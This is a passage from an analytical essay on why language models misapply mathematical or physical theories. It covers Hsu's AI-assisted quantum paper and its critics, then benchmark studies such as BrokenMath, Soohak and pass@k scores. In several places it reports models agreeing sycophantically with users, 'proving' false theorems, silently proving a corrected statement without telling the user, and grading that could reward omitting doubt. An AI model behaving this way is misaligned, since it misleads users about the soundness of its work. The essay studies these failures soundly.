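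GPT-5's idea was to apply the integrability condition to a theory with a state-dependent term. Call this term $\mathcal{N}_x[\Psi]$, so that the slice moves forward at $x$ according to $\mathcal{H}(x)+\mathcal{N}_x[\Psi]$. If we now push forward at $y$ first, the state changes, and the term at $x$ may change with it before we get there. Write $\delta_y\mathcal{N}_x$ for that change. Comparing the two orders again gives

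$$[\mathcal{H}(x),\mathcal{N}_y]+[\mathcal{N}_x,\mathcal{H}(y)]+[\mathcal{N}_x,\mathcal{N}_y]+i\hbar\,(\delta_y\mathcal{N}_x-\delta_x\mathcal{N}_y)=0 .$$

The last bracket is new. It vanishes in a linear theory, where the Hamiltonian does not react to the state.

Hsu tests the condition on three models. The first, $\mathcal{N}_x=\lambda\langle O(x)\rangle O(x)$, applies Weinberg's idea separately at each point. Evolving the state forward at $y$ changes the average at $x$ by an amount proportional to $\langle[\mathcal{H}(y)+\mathcal{N}_y,O(x)]\rangle$. If microcausality holds, this amount and the other commutators are zero, so the model satisfies the condition.

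In the second model, the term at $x$ depends on averages over a region of space. Pushing forward at $y$ can change those averages and therefore the term at $x$, so the condition fails. Hsu finds that the third model, Kaplan and Rajendran's, also fails, because the past light cones of $x$ and $y$ overlap.

The first result is awkward because Gisin and Polchinski had shown that Weinberg's theory permits faster-than-light signals. Hsu responds that microcausality breaks down in a nonlinear theory. In a linear theory, a single unitary operator (one that preserves probabilities) carries every state forward in time, so operators that commute continue to do so. In a nonlinear theory, the operator that carries a state forward depends on the state, so Hsu argues that operators that commute now may not commute later. Hsu therefore states in the abstract that nonlinear modifications violate the integrability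 conditions.

### Oppenheim's rebuttal

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, a technical note dated 9 December, compares Hsu's three models with linear ones built in the same way. He replaces the average $\langle O\rangle$ with the operator $O$ itself, which removes the dependence on the state. The results are the same in both columns:

| How the Hamiltonian is built | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
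|---|---|---|
| From quantities at one point | satisfies the condition | satisfies it, given microcausality |
| From quantities at two separate points | fails | fails |
| From quantities at a point and in its past | fails | fails |

So the condition separates local Hamiltonians from nonlocal ones but doesn't show whether a theory is linear. Hsu had tried it only on nonlinear models, which couldn't reveal this.

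Kajuri accepts the point but adds that a linear nonlocal model fails because the commutators are not zero, whereas Hsu's two nonlocal models fail because of the new bracket. The bracket therefore detects nonlocality in the averages that the ordinary condition would miss. Kajuri thinks this could still make the condition useful, although it can't rule out every pathological theory.

Oppenheim has made two criticisms of the paper. His essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) originally complained that the paper was unnecessary because physicists had known the answer for 35 years, and he wrote, "I have no reason to believe the paper is *wrong*." On 7 December he added an update saying that the AI had also pointed the wheel it reinvented "in the wrong direction", but he left the earlier sentence in, so it's easy to mistake for his final view. The technical note makes only the second,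 stronger criticism. The updated essay still calls the mathematics technically correct, so he objects to what the condition tests, not to how it was derived.

### How a nonlinear theory lets Alice signal to Bob

The criterion that Oppenheim credits to Gisin and Polchinski involves entangled particles and measurement, neither of which enters the integrability condition. Suppose that Alice and Bob are far apart and share two particles in the singlet state

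$$|\Psi^-\rangle=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|\!\uparrow\downarrow\rangle-|\!\downarrow\uparrow\rangle\big).$$

If Alice and Bob share two spins in the singlet state and measure them along the same direction, they always get opposite results. Let $Z_B$ be Bob's spin along the vertical axis, with values +1 and −1, and suppose that his Hamiltonian is $\lambda\langle Z_B\rangle Z_B$. In the singlet state $\langle Z_B\rangle=0$, so this Hamiltonian is zero. If Alice measures her spin along the vertical axis and finds it up, Bob's is now down, so $\langle Z_B\rangle=-1$ and his Hamiltonian becomes $-\lambda Z_B$. Alice's measurement has changed Bob's Hamiltonian from a distance, even though her operators commute with his.

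Oppenheim's example ends there, but Bob can't detect this change. His Hamiltonian rotates spins about the vertical axis, which doesn't affect a spin that points straight up or down. To send a message, Alice needs the option of measuring along a tilted axis, say halfway between the vertical $z$ axis and the horizontal $x$ axis.

If she does this, Bob's spin is equally likely to point in the direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ or in the opposite direction. In the first case $\langle Z_B\rangle=1/\sqrt2$, and in the second it is $-1/\sqrt2$. The Hamiltonian has opposite signs in the two cases, so the spins rotate in opposite senses. After a quarter turn they point along

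$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,1,1)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,1,-1).$$

Both have a positive $y$ component. If Bob measures along the $y$ axis, he gets +1 with probability $\tfrac12(1+1/\sqrt2)$, or about 85%. If Alice had measured along the vertical axis, he would get +1 half the time. With many pairs, Bob can work out her choice of axis before light from her could reach him.

In linear quantum mechanics, both spins would rotate in the same direction. Their $y$ components would then be opposite, and Bob would get +1 half the time whichever axis Alice chose.

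The argument assumes that Alice's measurement changes Bob's state instantly. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, drop that assumption and develop a nonlinear theory in which a measurement affects the state only in its future light cone. They argue that this prevents faster-than-light signalling. So Gisin and Polchinski's result does not rule out every nonlinear theory. It does apply to Weinberg's theory with the usual account of measurement, where there is nothing for Hsu's integrability condition to detect.

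### Losing causality without losing covariance

Lajos Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, agrees with Hsu that integrability ensures covariance, meaning that the evolution does not depend on how spacetime is sliced. But he argues that the local nonlinear model satisfies the integrability condition, contrary to what he calls the central claim of Hsu's paper.

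The disagreement comes down to whether microcausality survives. It is true that no single unitary operator works for all states. But once we fix the initial state, its whole history is fixed, and there is a definite unitary operator $U$ for that history. If two operators $A$ and $B$ commute at the start, then

$$[U^\dagger A U,\;U^\dagger B U]=U^\dagger[A,B]\,U=0,$$

so they still commute later. Diósi gives this argument at greater length in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026), which he says grew out of his disagreement with Hsu. Kajuri had noticed a weakness in the same step. Hsu's argument shows at most that microcausality might fail, and Kajuri suspected that for a local model it doesn't.

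Diósi also objects to how the paper uses earlier work. In 2014 Hsu and Ho found that a nonlinear theory could instantly entangle two distant systems, and the 2025 paper presents this as support for the breakdown of microcausality. According to Diósi, the nonlinearity in that earlier work was already nonlocal. A local nonlinearity does not create entanglement. Gisin's argument starts with particles that are already entangled, and the signal arises when someone measures one of them.

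Diósi and Oppenheim therefore agree about how the signal arises but disagree about what it implies. Oppenheim says that Weinberg's local model violates Lorentz invariance (the central symmetry of special relativity) because Alice can affect Bob's Hamiltonian. Diósi says that the equation remains covariant and that only causality is lost. They disagree partly about whether measurement belongs in the definition of covariance. If it does, GPT-5's condition leaves out measurement, which is essential. If it doesn't, the condition is a reasonable test, but Hsu drew the wrong conclusion from it.

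Fedida and Kent side with Diósi on integrability. They write that critics have rebutted Hsu's analysis and that integrability depends on whether the Hamiltonian density is local. Their own model, like Kaplan and Rajendran's, depends on what happened in the past light cone. They argue that it satisfies the integrability condition because pushing the slice forward at $y$ can't alter anything in the past of $x$. Hsu got a nonzero result for Kaplan and Rajendran's model by evaluating past quantities in the state on the current slice, which changes when the slice is pushed forward at $y$. If Fedida and Kent's reasoning also applies to Kaplan and Rajendran's model, the failure comes from how Hsu wrote the model down, and his paper loses the result that Kajuri considered potentially its most important.

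### How Hsu worked with the models

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu describes how he produced the paper. He says he was testing several models on the 2014 paper, a subject he knew well enough to judge their answers. According to Hsu, GPT-5 summarised it perfectly, then proposed using the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation and wrote down the equations at the core of the new paper. Kajuri notes that Hsu had given the model a substantial hint by telling it to consider the quantum state of the whole field. Kajuri thinks the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation was a natural choice after that hint, but that turning slice independence into a test for nonlinear theories was a neat idea.

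Hsu calls his method "Generator–Verifier". One model instance generates a step, a separate instance critiques it, and this repeats until their outputs agree. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final checks. The notes to *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of his podcast Manifold, list a detour into axiomatic field theory under "wild goose chases".

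A second model can catch a wrong sign or a missing term. The central derivation here has no such slip. The paper even checks it in a second way, by applying two small deformations in each order and subtracting, which gives the same expression. That is good evidence that the condition correctly describes independence from the slicing. It is no evidence that a theory which meets the condition is free of faster-than-light signals. To find that out, a verifier would have to leave the derivation and try the condition on a case with a known answer, such as the singlet. (The microcausality step is different. A verifier could have found that mistake by checking the argument itself.)

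Oppenheim also asked three later models, all from late 2025, to review the finished paper. He reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the flaw until he pointed them to it. The trial was informal, and his note doesn't give the prompts. GPT-5.1 then replied that his challenge was "exactly the right one", but this doesn't show that his criticism is correct, since such models tend to agree with their users, as he complains in the same note. He also used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish the note and to simulate a round of peer review.

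### Hsu's replies

Hsu replied to Oppenheim in the comments under the essay, asking whether he thought Kaplan and Rajendran's model avoids Gisin and Polchinski's argument, as the model's inventors believe. Hsu wrote that the model fails the new condition, so the condition may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He added that physicists still propose nonlinear theories, that real impossibility theorems are notoriously hard to prove, and that the question deserves a closer look using field theory.

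This fairly answers the complaint that the paper was unnecessary. If an existing argument doesn't cover a model, a new test that excludes the model would add something, and Oppenheim grants in his essay that a field-theoretic analysis of this one could have been worthwhile. But Hsu doesn't explain in his comment why a local theory that permits signalling meets the condition. Oppenheim also maintains in his technical note that Gisin and Polchinski's argument does cover Kaplan and Rajendran's model.

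Kajuri and Hsu discussed the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation itself. In the 1990s Torre and Varadarajan showed that in more than two spacetime dimensions, the evolution of even a free field between arbitrary slices is not generally given by a unitary operator on the usual space of states. Kajuri concluded that the paper's starting point might be unsound. Hsu replied that the theorem concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas his condition concerns only infinitesimal deformations. Kajuri asked Varadarajan about this, and he answered that the infinitesimal deformations are ill-defined too. Hsu then suggested that the condition might still hold in a theory that ignores very short distances, which Kajuri thought was not implausible.

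The exchanges have been civil. Oppenheim and Diósi both thank Hsu for discussing the matter with them, and he linked to a recorded conversation with Kajuri and Oppenheim from his podcast page. In *How useful is AI for research?* in February 2026, Hsu again presented the paper as the first in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI, while comparing such systems to a brilliant but unreliable colleague.

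### What the author and the referees missed

Hsu had published on nonlinear quantum mechanics a decade earlier, and at least one referee read the manuscript closely enough to prompt an additional calculation. The podcast notes describe this test of Kaplan and Rajendran's model as "referee-driven". The paper still appeared with the claim that Diósi disputes. Peter Woit, who strongly criticizes the paper in his blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, concedes that it "is not obviously nonsense" and that an expert needs some effort to find the flaws.

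In the preprint's acknowledgements, Hsu says he used AI models primarily to check results, format the text and explore related work. He does not mention there that the main idea came from GPT-5, though he disclosed this in the companion article. A reader of Woit's post objected to the omission. Knowing the idea's origin might have made a referee more suspicious of the framework, although the mathematics would have looked the same.

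Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who commented on the same post, thought the word "nonsense" was too harsh. She wrote that hundreds or thousands of peer-reviewed papers confuse nonlocality with nonlinearity or make similar mistakes, and that GPT's output is probably no worse than the average publication in the field. She gives no count, but her comparison is a good reason not to treat the error as unique to machines. The Decoder reports that Hsu has warned that non-experts who use AI in frontier research will probably produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output", but in this case an expert was in charge throughout.

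### Is it a framework hallucination?

On Oppenheim's account, this case comes close to meeting the definition of framework hallucination. The paper aims to determine when nonlinear quantum mechanics conflicts with relativity. Its reasoning is careful, but its framework leaves out measurement on entangled particles, so the premise that this framework captures the conflict is false.

On Diósi's account, the framework suits the question, at least if the question is about covariance, and the error is the single false claim that microcausality breaks down. Correcting that claim would repair the argument and reverse its conclusion for local models. The $\Phi^4$ argument could not be repaired this way, because without its false premise it had no way to reach the right answer. Hsu also argues for the claim openly, in a whole section of the paper.

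The paper's wording makes it hard to choose between these accounts. It says at the start that it will examine independence from the slicing, which favours Diósi's reading. But it also says that Gisin and Polchinski "reached the same conclusion", as if faster-than-light signalling and dependence on the slicing were one problem. A test for dependence on the slicing would then count as a test for signalling, which is the confusion Oppenheim describes.

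It is also unclear how much of the error came from GPT-5. The model proposed the condition, but the condition's derivation is sound. The microcausality argument relies partly on Hsu's 2014 paper, and Kajuri was not sure whether the AI was to blame for it.

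## Why does a model choose a theory that does not fit, and stay with it?

Framework hallucination involves two mistakes. The model picks a theory that doesn't fit the problem, and then it keeps using it despite many chances to catch the error during the derivation. A model that starts Hairer's three-dimensional question with Gaussian theory could still recover, for example by checking whether the two measures are equivalent. The two mistakes may have different causes, so an experiment that identifies the cause of one may not identify the cause of the other.

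Researchers gathered most of the evidence by changing a problem or an instruction and reading what the model wrote. None of the experiments described below traces the choice of a theory through a model's internal computations, so every cause proposed here is inferred from behaviour.

### Problems that look alike

The simplest explanation for the choice is that the problem resembles others where the theory fits. The wording of a problem is good evidence of which theory a textbook would use, and a language model learns these associations from its training text. They fail when two problems have nearly the same wording but need different theories. Hairer's question is an example, because changing "three" to "two" makes the Gaussian argument correct.

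A small theorem shows how much error this can cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues consider a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". Both openings end in "out of", so the model must treat them identically. If it chooses "her mind" with probability $q$, it is wrong with probability $1-q$ in the first sentence and $q$ in the second. Its average error rate is therefore 1/2 whatever $q$ is.

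The same arithmetic applies to any solver that picks a theory using only the features that two problems share. If it ignores the dimension, it will use the Gaussian argument equally often in two dimensions and in three, and will choose wrongly half the time on average. Current models process the whole question, including the dimension, so resemblance can explain the error only if the word "three" has too little influence on their choice of method, which the theorem doesn't show.

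### Physics with different laws

A second possible cause is that some theories are far more common in training text than others, so a model may apply a common theory even when the problem needs an unusual one. The strong-prior errors in quantum field theory fit this description, but the familiar formula and the right one there belong to the same subject, so it is hard to tell whether the errors come from a strong habit or a misunderstanding.

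*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) separates habit from knowledge by describing worlds in which ordinary physics is wrong. Models get no laws for these worlds, only 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, such as a block moving at its full steady pace the instant someone starts to pull it. They must work out rules that explain the observations, restate the rules precisely, predict what happens in new situations, and then review their own work. Each stage runs in a fresh session that contains only the model's earlier written answers.

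Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in three worlds:

| World | How it works | Trials with the physics right at every stage |
|---|---|---|
| $F = mv$ | force sets speed, not acceleration | 9 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | heavier things fall faster, and a pushed cart stops when the push ends | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 15 |

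(Zhang's own figure for the first world is 6 of 15, because three GPT-5.5 trials had the physics right but organised their rules badly.)

In the $F = mv$ world, Gemini failed to find the rules in four of its five trials, and Zhang reports that it returned to $F = ma$ each time. Yet Gemini still passed every prediction test in three of those four trials. Fully Newtonian rules should have led to wrong predictions, so its tendency to return to $F = ma$ was probably weaker than the four failures suggest.

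Decay World gives the clearest evidence. All 60 of the models' numerical predictions there had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong size because the models had gone back to relations from standard physics. Most often they assumed that energy was decaying and calculated the measured quantity from it. For example, a weight on a spring might start swinging back and forth with an amplitude of 10 cm. By the rule of this world, the amplitude shrinks by 1% a second, so after 100 seconds it is $10\times0.99^{100}$, or about 3.7 cm. If energy shrinks by 1% a second instead, the amplitude shrinks more slowly, because energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude. After 100 seconds the amplitude is then $10\times0.99^{50}$, or about 6 cm.

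This is close to framework hallucination, since the model calculates correctly with a relation that doesn't hold in the world of the problem. It also bears on the resemblance explanation, because the models fell back on standard physics even though Zhang kept technical terms like "energy" and "force" out of the observations. Everyday words such as "spring" and "cart" may have been enough.

The study doesn't prove that frequency in training text is the cause. Zhang didn't measure how often each theory appears there, and a model might also favour standard physics because it is true. The models in the study also have to discover the laws, whereas in an ordinary framework hallucination the problem states its conditions and the model fails to compare them with the theory.

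The scoring makes some failures look worse than they are. Zhang banned certain physics terms and counted naming a banned idea as using it, even when a model did so only to reject it. In one Aristotelian trial, Claude wrote that it would not silently import the standard answer that a feather falls just like an iron ball. Zhang lists this sentence among the leaks from Newtonian physics, although Claude was identifying the risk of such a leak. Each model had five trials in each world, so a few such verdicts can noticeably change the totals.

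### Taking away the usual method

Another way to test the choice is to edit a familiar problem so that its standard solution no longer works. For example, the smallest value of $x+1/x$ for positive $x$ is 2, because the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives $x+1/x\ge2$, with equality at $x=1$. If we now require $x\ge2$, the inequality is still true, but $x=1$ is no longer allowed, and the smallest value is 2.5. A solver who answers 2 has used the usual method without checking that equality can occur.

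The 2025 benchmark MATH-Perturb applies this idea to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. Each problem has a simple variant that the original method still solves and a hard variant that it doesn't. On the hard variants, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. MATH-Perturb also reports that models applied learned methods without checking whether they still suited the problem. The fall in accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because the hard variants may simply be more difficult. Someone has to read the solutions to see which method the model used.

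Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. Zhang notes that accuracy fell by more than 60 points in some cases on GSM-NoOp, a 2024 test that adds irrelevant remarks to school word problems. A remark that mentions a number can lead a model to use that number in a calculation. This supports the idea that surface cues trigger methods, but deciding whether to subtract a number is very different from choosing a theory of random fields, and both tests used models that are now old.

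### Checks that authors leave out

Mathematicians often write "by dominated convergence" without naming the dominating function, because their readers can supply it. In such text the theorem's name is often followed directly by its conclusion, and a model trained on it may learn to reproduce that pattern without checking that a dominating function exists. Papers also mostly present methods that worked, so they contain few examples of someone trying a theorem, finding that a hypothesis fails, and giving up on the theorem.

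This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Guo and colleagues catalogued "hidden assumption" errors, which show that models skip such checks but don't show that they learned to do so from published proofs.

Interviews with problem writers show that experts know a good deal that the literature leaves out. For *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, 64 mathematicians wrote new problems. Some built them around "folklore-level reasoning", which combines standard facts and rules of thumb that a professional could work out but nobody has published as a theorem. Contributors also found it much easier to defeat models when the relevant mathematics was missing from accessible papers, scattered among obscure ones, or behind paywalls. This does not show how models fail on such problems. They might apply the wrong theory or apply the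 right one badly.

In a controlled experiment, researchers could train two otherwise identical models on the same proofs, writing out the steps that check each theorem's hypotheses for one model and deleting them for the other. If the second model misapplied more theorems, the missing checks would be a cause.

### Building on what is already there

A model may stay with a theory partly because of how it produces text. It writes one small piece at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its input. In most documents, later paragraphs agree with earlier ones, so a model that has written "$\mu$ is equivalent to the free field" is likely to continue with consequences of that claim. Training can counteract this tendency, and reasoning models sometimes abandon an approach halfway through.

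An experiment in *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) comes close to testing this. The researchers measured how often models "prove" 504 false theorems built from 2025 mathematics competitions. In one version, they first asked the model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with one of the false theorems, and then asked it to prove what looked like its own work. False proofs became more common, by up to 15.6 percentage points depending on the model.

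So a false statement does more damage when it appears to come from the model itself. But the researchers inserted a theorem rather than a method and asked for a proof, which a model may take as a sign that the theorem is true, whoever wrote it. A more direct test would start the reasoning trace with an unsuitable theory and measure how often the model abandons it.

Decay World provides some evidence against a strong version of this explanation, in which models simply stick to what they have written. In three trials, the model stated the unusual rules correctly, restated them correctly, and still failed the predictions, even though its own earlier text favoured the right theory.

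### Can a model find its own mistake?

A model that builds on an early mistake could still find it by rereading. In Zhang's study, a model's final task was to say which of its earlier answers, if any, contained an error. In 22 of the 30 trials with at least one physics error, the model reported none (5 of 6 in the $F = mv$ world, 7 of 9 in the Aristotelian world and 10 of 15 in Decay World). The review ran in a fresh session, so the model wasn't just continuing its earlier train of thought. It may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the error at either stage, or it may have been inclined to approve of any coherent text. Zhang doesn't claim to know which. The figures cover only trials that contained errors, so they don't show how often a model would criticise correct work.

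A model can write out the evidence against its answer and still not use it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how to grade university-level proofs, included a task that asked for a proof of a false statement in abstract algebra. An expert wrote that OpenAI's o3-deep-research "does all the work to show that the statement is wrong without noticing it". Its response still asserted that the statement was correct. On another false statement, about minimum spanning trees, GPT-5 Pro identified the problem but then offered a proof of a different false claim.

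Repeated review helps somewhat. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models check and revise their own proofs, which cut the rate of false proofs by 12.5 points for the smaller model and 7.6 for the larger. The smaller model still gave false proofs for 43.1% of the false theorems. Having each model write four responses and pick the best brought modest gains, but the models often picked a false proof even when another of the four had avoided the error.

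Self-review could even make a framework hallucination more polished, if the model mended individual steps without questioning the theory behind them. (Review by a different model raises separate questions.)

### When does a guess pay?

Training and evaluation can also reward a model for finishing an argument that it should have abandoned. Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

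$$p\cdot1+(1-p)\cdot0=p .$$

Saying "I don't know" scores 0, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A solver that is 95% sure its theory doesn't fit should still give the theory's answer if it has nothing better. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including the two devoted to mathematics, grade answers only as right or wrong.

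They propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$, telling the model what it is, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. Answering now pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0 .$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$.

For $t=0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. A solver with a 60% chance of being right can expect $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ points and should decline. With an 80% chance the expected score is $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$, so it should answer. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

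The argument probably extends to unstated premises. An honest solver might write, "This follows if $\mu$ is equivalent to the free field, which I have not checked." A strict grader could give that no credit because it is incomplete. Asserting the equivalence might get full marks if the grader misses the gap, so training against such a grader could reward a model for leaving out the doubt.

The derivation describes a perfect test-taker, so it doesn't show what training has done to any particular model. Kalai and colleagues do reproduce a comparison from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. This is consistent with their account, but it doesn't test the effect of scoring rules, because reinforcement learning changed many things at once.

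The incentive also explains only part of why a model stays with a theory that does not fit. It encourages answering over declining, but under either scoring rule, switching to a theory that fits would raise $p$ and therefore the expected score. If a model stays with the wrong theory when it could have found the right one, it must have failed to detect the problem or misestimated its chances.

For the same reason, penalties work only if the model can estimate those chances. Suppose a coherent derivation leaves it 90% confident in an answer when the true probability is 20%. With $t=0.75$, answering gains 0.6 points on average by the model's estimate, so it answers, but the true average is a loss of 2.2 points. The evidence on such estimates is discouraging. Petrov and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each false theorem from two Qwen models and selected one by the model's reported confidence.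 Neither the most nor the least confident response was much better than usual, and the largest improvement was 6.4 points. A measure that required access to the model's parameters didn't work either.

### Do models reject false or impossible problems?

If models often answer when they shouldn't, they should do badly on ill-posed problems. Son and colleagues tested this with 99 problems that mathematicians had submitted for Soohak and reviewers had rejected. Some contain contradictions, some lack a necessary assumption, and some have more than one answer. A response counts as correct only if it identifies the problem as ill-posed, and a refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics gets no credit.

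The table compares these results with scores on Soohak's 340 hardest well-posed problems. All figures are averages over three attempts.

| Model | Hard problems solved | Flawed problems identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 13.9% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

GLM-5 was among the weakest models at solving hard problems but the best at spotting flawed ones, though it still missed half of them. It identified 74% of the flawed problems at least once in three attempts, so it could often detect the flaw but didn't do so reliably.

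When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reasoned harder and longer, the share of hard problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the share of flawed problems it identified fell from 60.6% to 55.6%. Son and colleagues leave the reason open.

The false theorems in BrokenMath are a different kind of trap, because each one is a clear but untrue statement. One original problem asks for all functions on a certain set of integers that satisfy $f(xy+c)=f(x)+f(y)$, and the only solution is the zero function. The altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero solution exists. A language model drafted the alterations, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined them.

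GPT-5 was the best of the ten models that Petrov and colleagues tested, and it "proved" 29.0% of the false theorems. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the worst, at 70.2%. A model is more likely to accept a false theorem when the original problem is too hard for it. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version 47.7% of the time when it had not solved the original, and still did so 21.5% of the time when it had.

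Instructing DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before proving it cut its rate by 34.1 points, so the model must have been able to detect many of these errors but had not checked for them. Most of the gains came from responses that proved the corrected theorem without telling the user that the original was false.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 date from 2025, and models have become much better at mathematics since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scores 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 74% on research-level questions. It also reports that current models still often claim to prove false statements. MathArena tests for this with BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false claims based on recent research papers.

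All these tests give only indirect evidence about framework hallucination, because the flaw they test for is in the question. A model that "proves" a false theorem accepts the user's claim, perhaps partly because it tends to agree with users. In the Hahn series and $\Phi^4$ cases, the questions were sound and the model introduced the false premise itself, so it should have found another theory rather than declined to answer. A model could therefore learn to reject every flawed question in Soohak and still use Gaussian theory where it doesn't apply. The scores also combine different errors, since a model can "prove" a false theorem through an algebra mistake or an invented lemma while using a suitable theory.

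## What do evaluations in advanced mathematics show?

Evaluations of advanced mathematics produce final-answer scores, counts of error types in proofs, and mathematicians' reports on particular mistakes. A final-answer score shows how often a model was wrong, but not why. An error count shows which kinds of mistake graders found, but the categories only partly overlap with framework hallucination. A mathematician's report can identify the theory a model misapplied and the condition that failed, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

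### How the research-level benchmarks work

Riemann-Bench consists of 25 problems that Garre and colleagues collected from mathematics professors, graduate students and former olympiad medallists with doctorates. The contributors drew on their own research and routinely needed weeks to solve the problems. Each problem has one closed-form answer, graded without partial credit. If the answer can be written in several equivalent forms, a program checks for equivalence.

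Before a problem entered the benchmark, two experts had to solve it without seeing the contributor's solution. They also looked for ambiguity and missing information, and Surge AI revised or dropped the problems that failed. These checks matter for framework hallucination because an ambiguous problem might fit two theories, and a wrong official answer would make a correct argument look like a failure.

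Garre and colleagues ran each model 100 times on each problem, for a total of 2,500 runs per model. The models could run Python code, use search tools and write with no length limit. So the model that credited "M. Getz" with a theorem about generalized scales could have searched for that theorem before relying on it.

MILLENNIUM-BENCH has a similar design. According to *Where Deduction Breaks Down*, its problems span nine domains, including mathematical physics, topology and measure-theoretic probability, and five models each attempted every problem in 100 independent runs.

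### What pass@k measures

Both benchmarks report scores as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose that a model makes n runs and c of them are correct. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k runs in which every run is wrong. With 6 correct runs in 100, pass@1 is $1-94/100$, or 6%. For three attempts,

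$$\text{pass@}3 = 1-\frac{94\times93\times92}{100\times99\times98}\approx 17\% .$$

Very different results can produce the same average score on a benchmark. A model that scores 6% on 25 problems might have a 6% chance of solving each one. Or it might always solve one problem, solve another half the time, and never solve the other 23. Its pass@3, the expected share of problems solved at least once in three attempts, would be about 17% in the first case but only 7.5% in the second, because extra attempts can't help with the 24 problems that the model always or never solves.

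The best scores on MILLENNIUM-BENCH were 24% for pass@1 and 39% for pass@3. If a model had a 24% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@3 would be about 56%. The best model's successes must therefore have been concentrated on some problems, and it probably failed at many others almost every time.

Neither number shows whether the failed runs repeat one mistake. Ninety-four wrong runs could all use the same unsuitable theory, or they could contain unrelated errors. If the wording of a problem leads a model to a theory, we would expect many runs to repeat the same mistake. Researchers could check this by counting how often each wrong answer appears, since a strange number like $2^{299}$ is unlikely to recur by chance.

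### Why the published scores differ

The highest published pass@1 scores are 24% on MILLENNIUM-BENCH, 10% on the Millenium-Bench leaderboard that Surge AI last updated on 6 March 2026, and 6% in the Riemann-Bench paper. The same models appear on the leaderboard and in the Riemann-Bench paper, so newer models don't explain the gap between 10% and 6%.

| Model | Millenium-Bench leaderboard, March 2026 | Riemann-Bench paper |
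|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | not listed | 3% |

Either the problems or the test conditions must differ. The problems probably overlap but are not identical. The Hahn series problem appears in both, and the leaderboard page displays two other samples. One uses Eynard–Orantin topological recursion, a procedure that computes a sequence of quantities from a curve. Garre and colleagues also mention this subject as one where models can fail. The other sample asks for the number of 12-vertex graphs with a certain property.

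A small difference between the sets would be enough. In a set of 25, each problem is worth 4 percentage points, so replacing one problem a model never solves with one it always solves would raise its score from 6% to 10%. Running each problem 100 times gives a precise score for those 25 problems, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from choosing only 25.

The 24% from *Where Deduction Breaks Down* is harder to interpret because the abstract gives neither the number of problems nor the names of the five models. The higher score could reflect easier problems, a stronger model, or both, so 6%, 10% and 24% are not a reliable record of progress.

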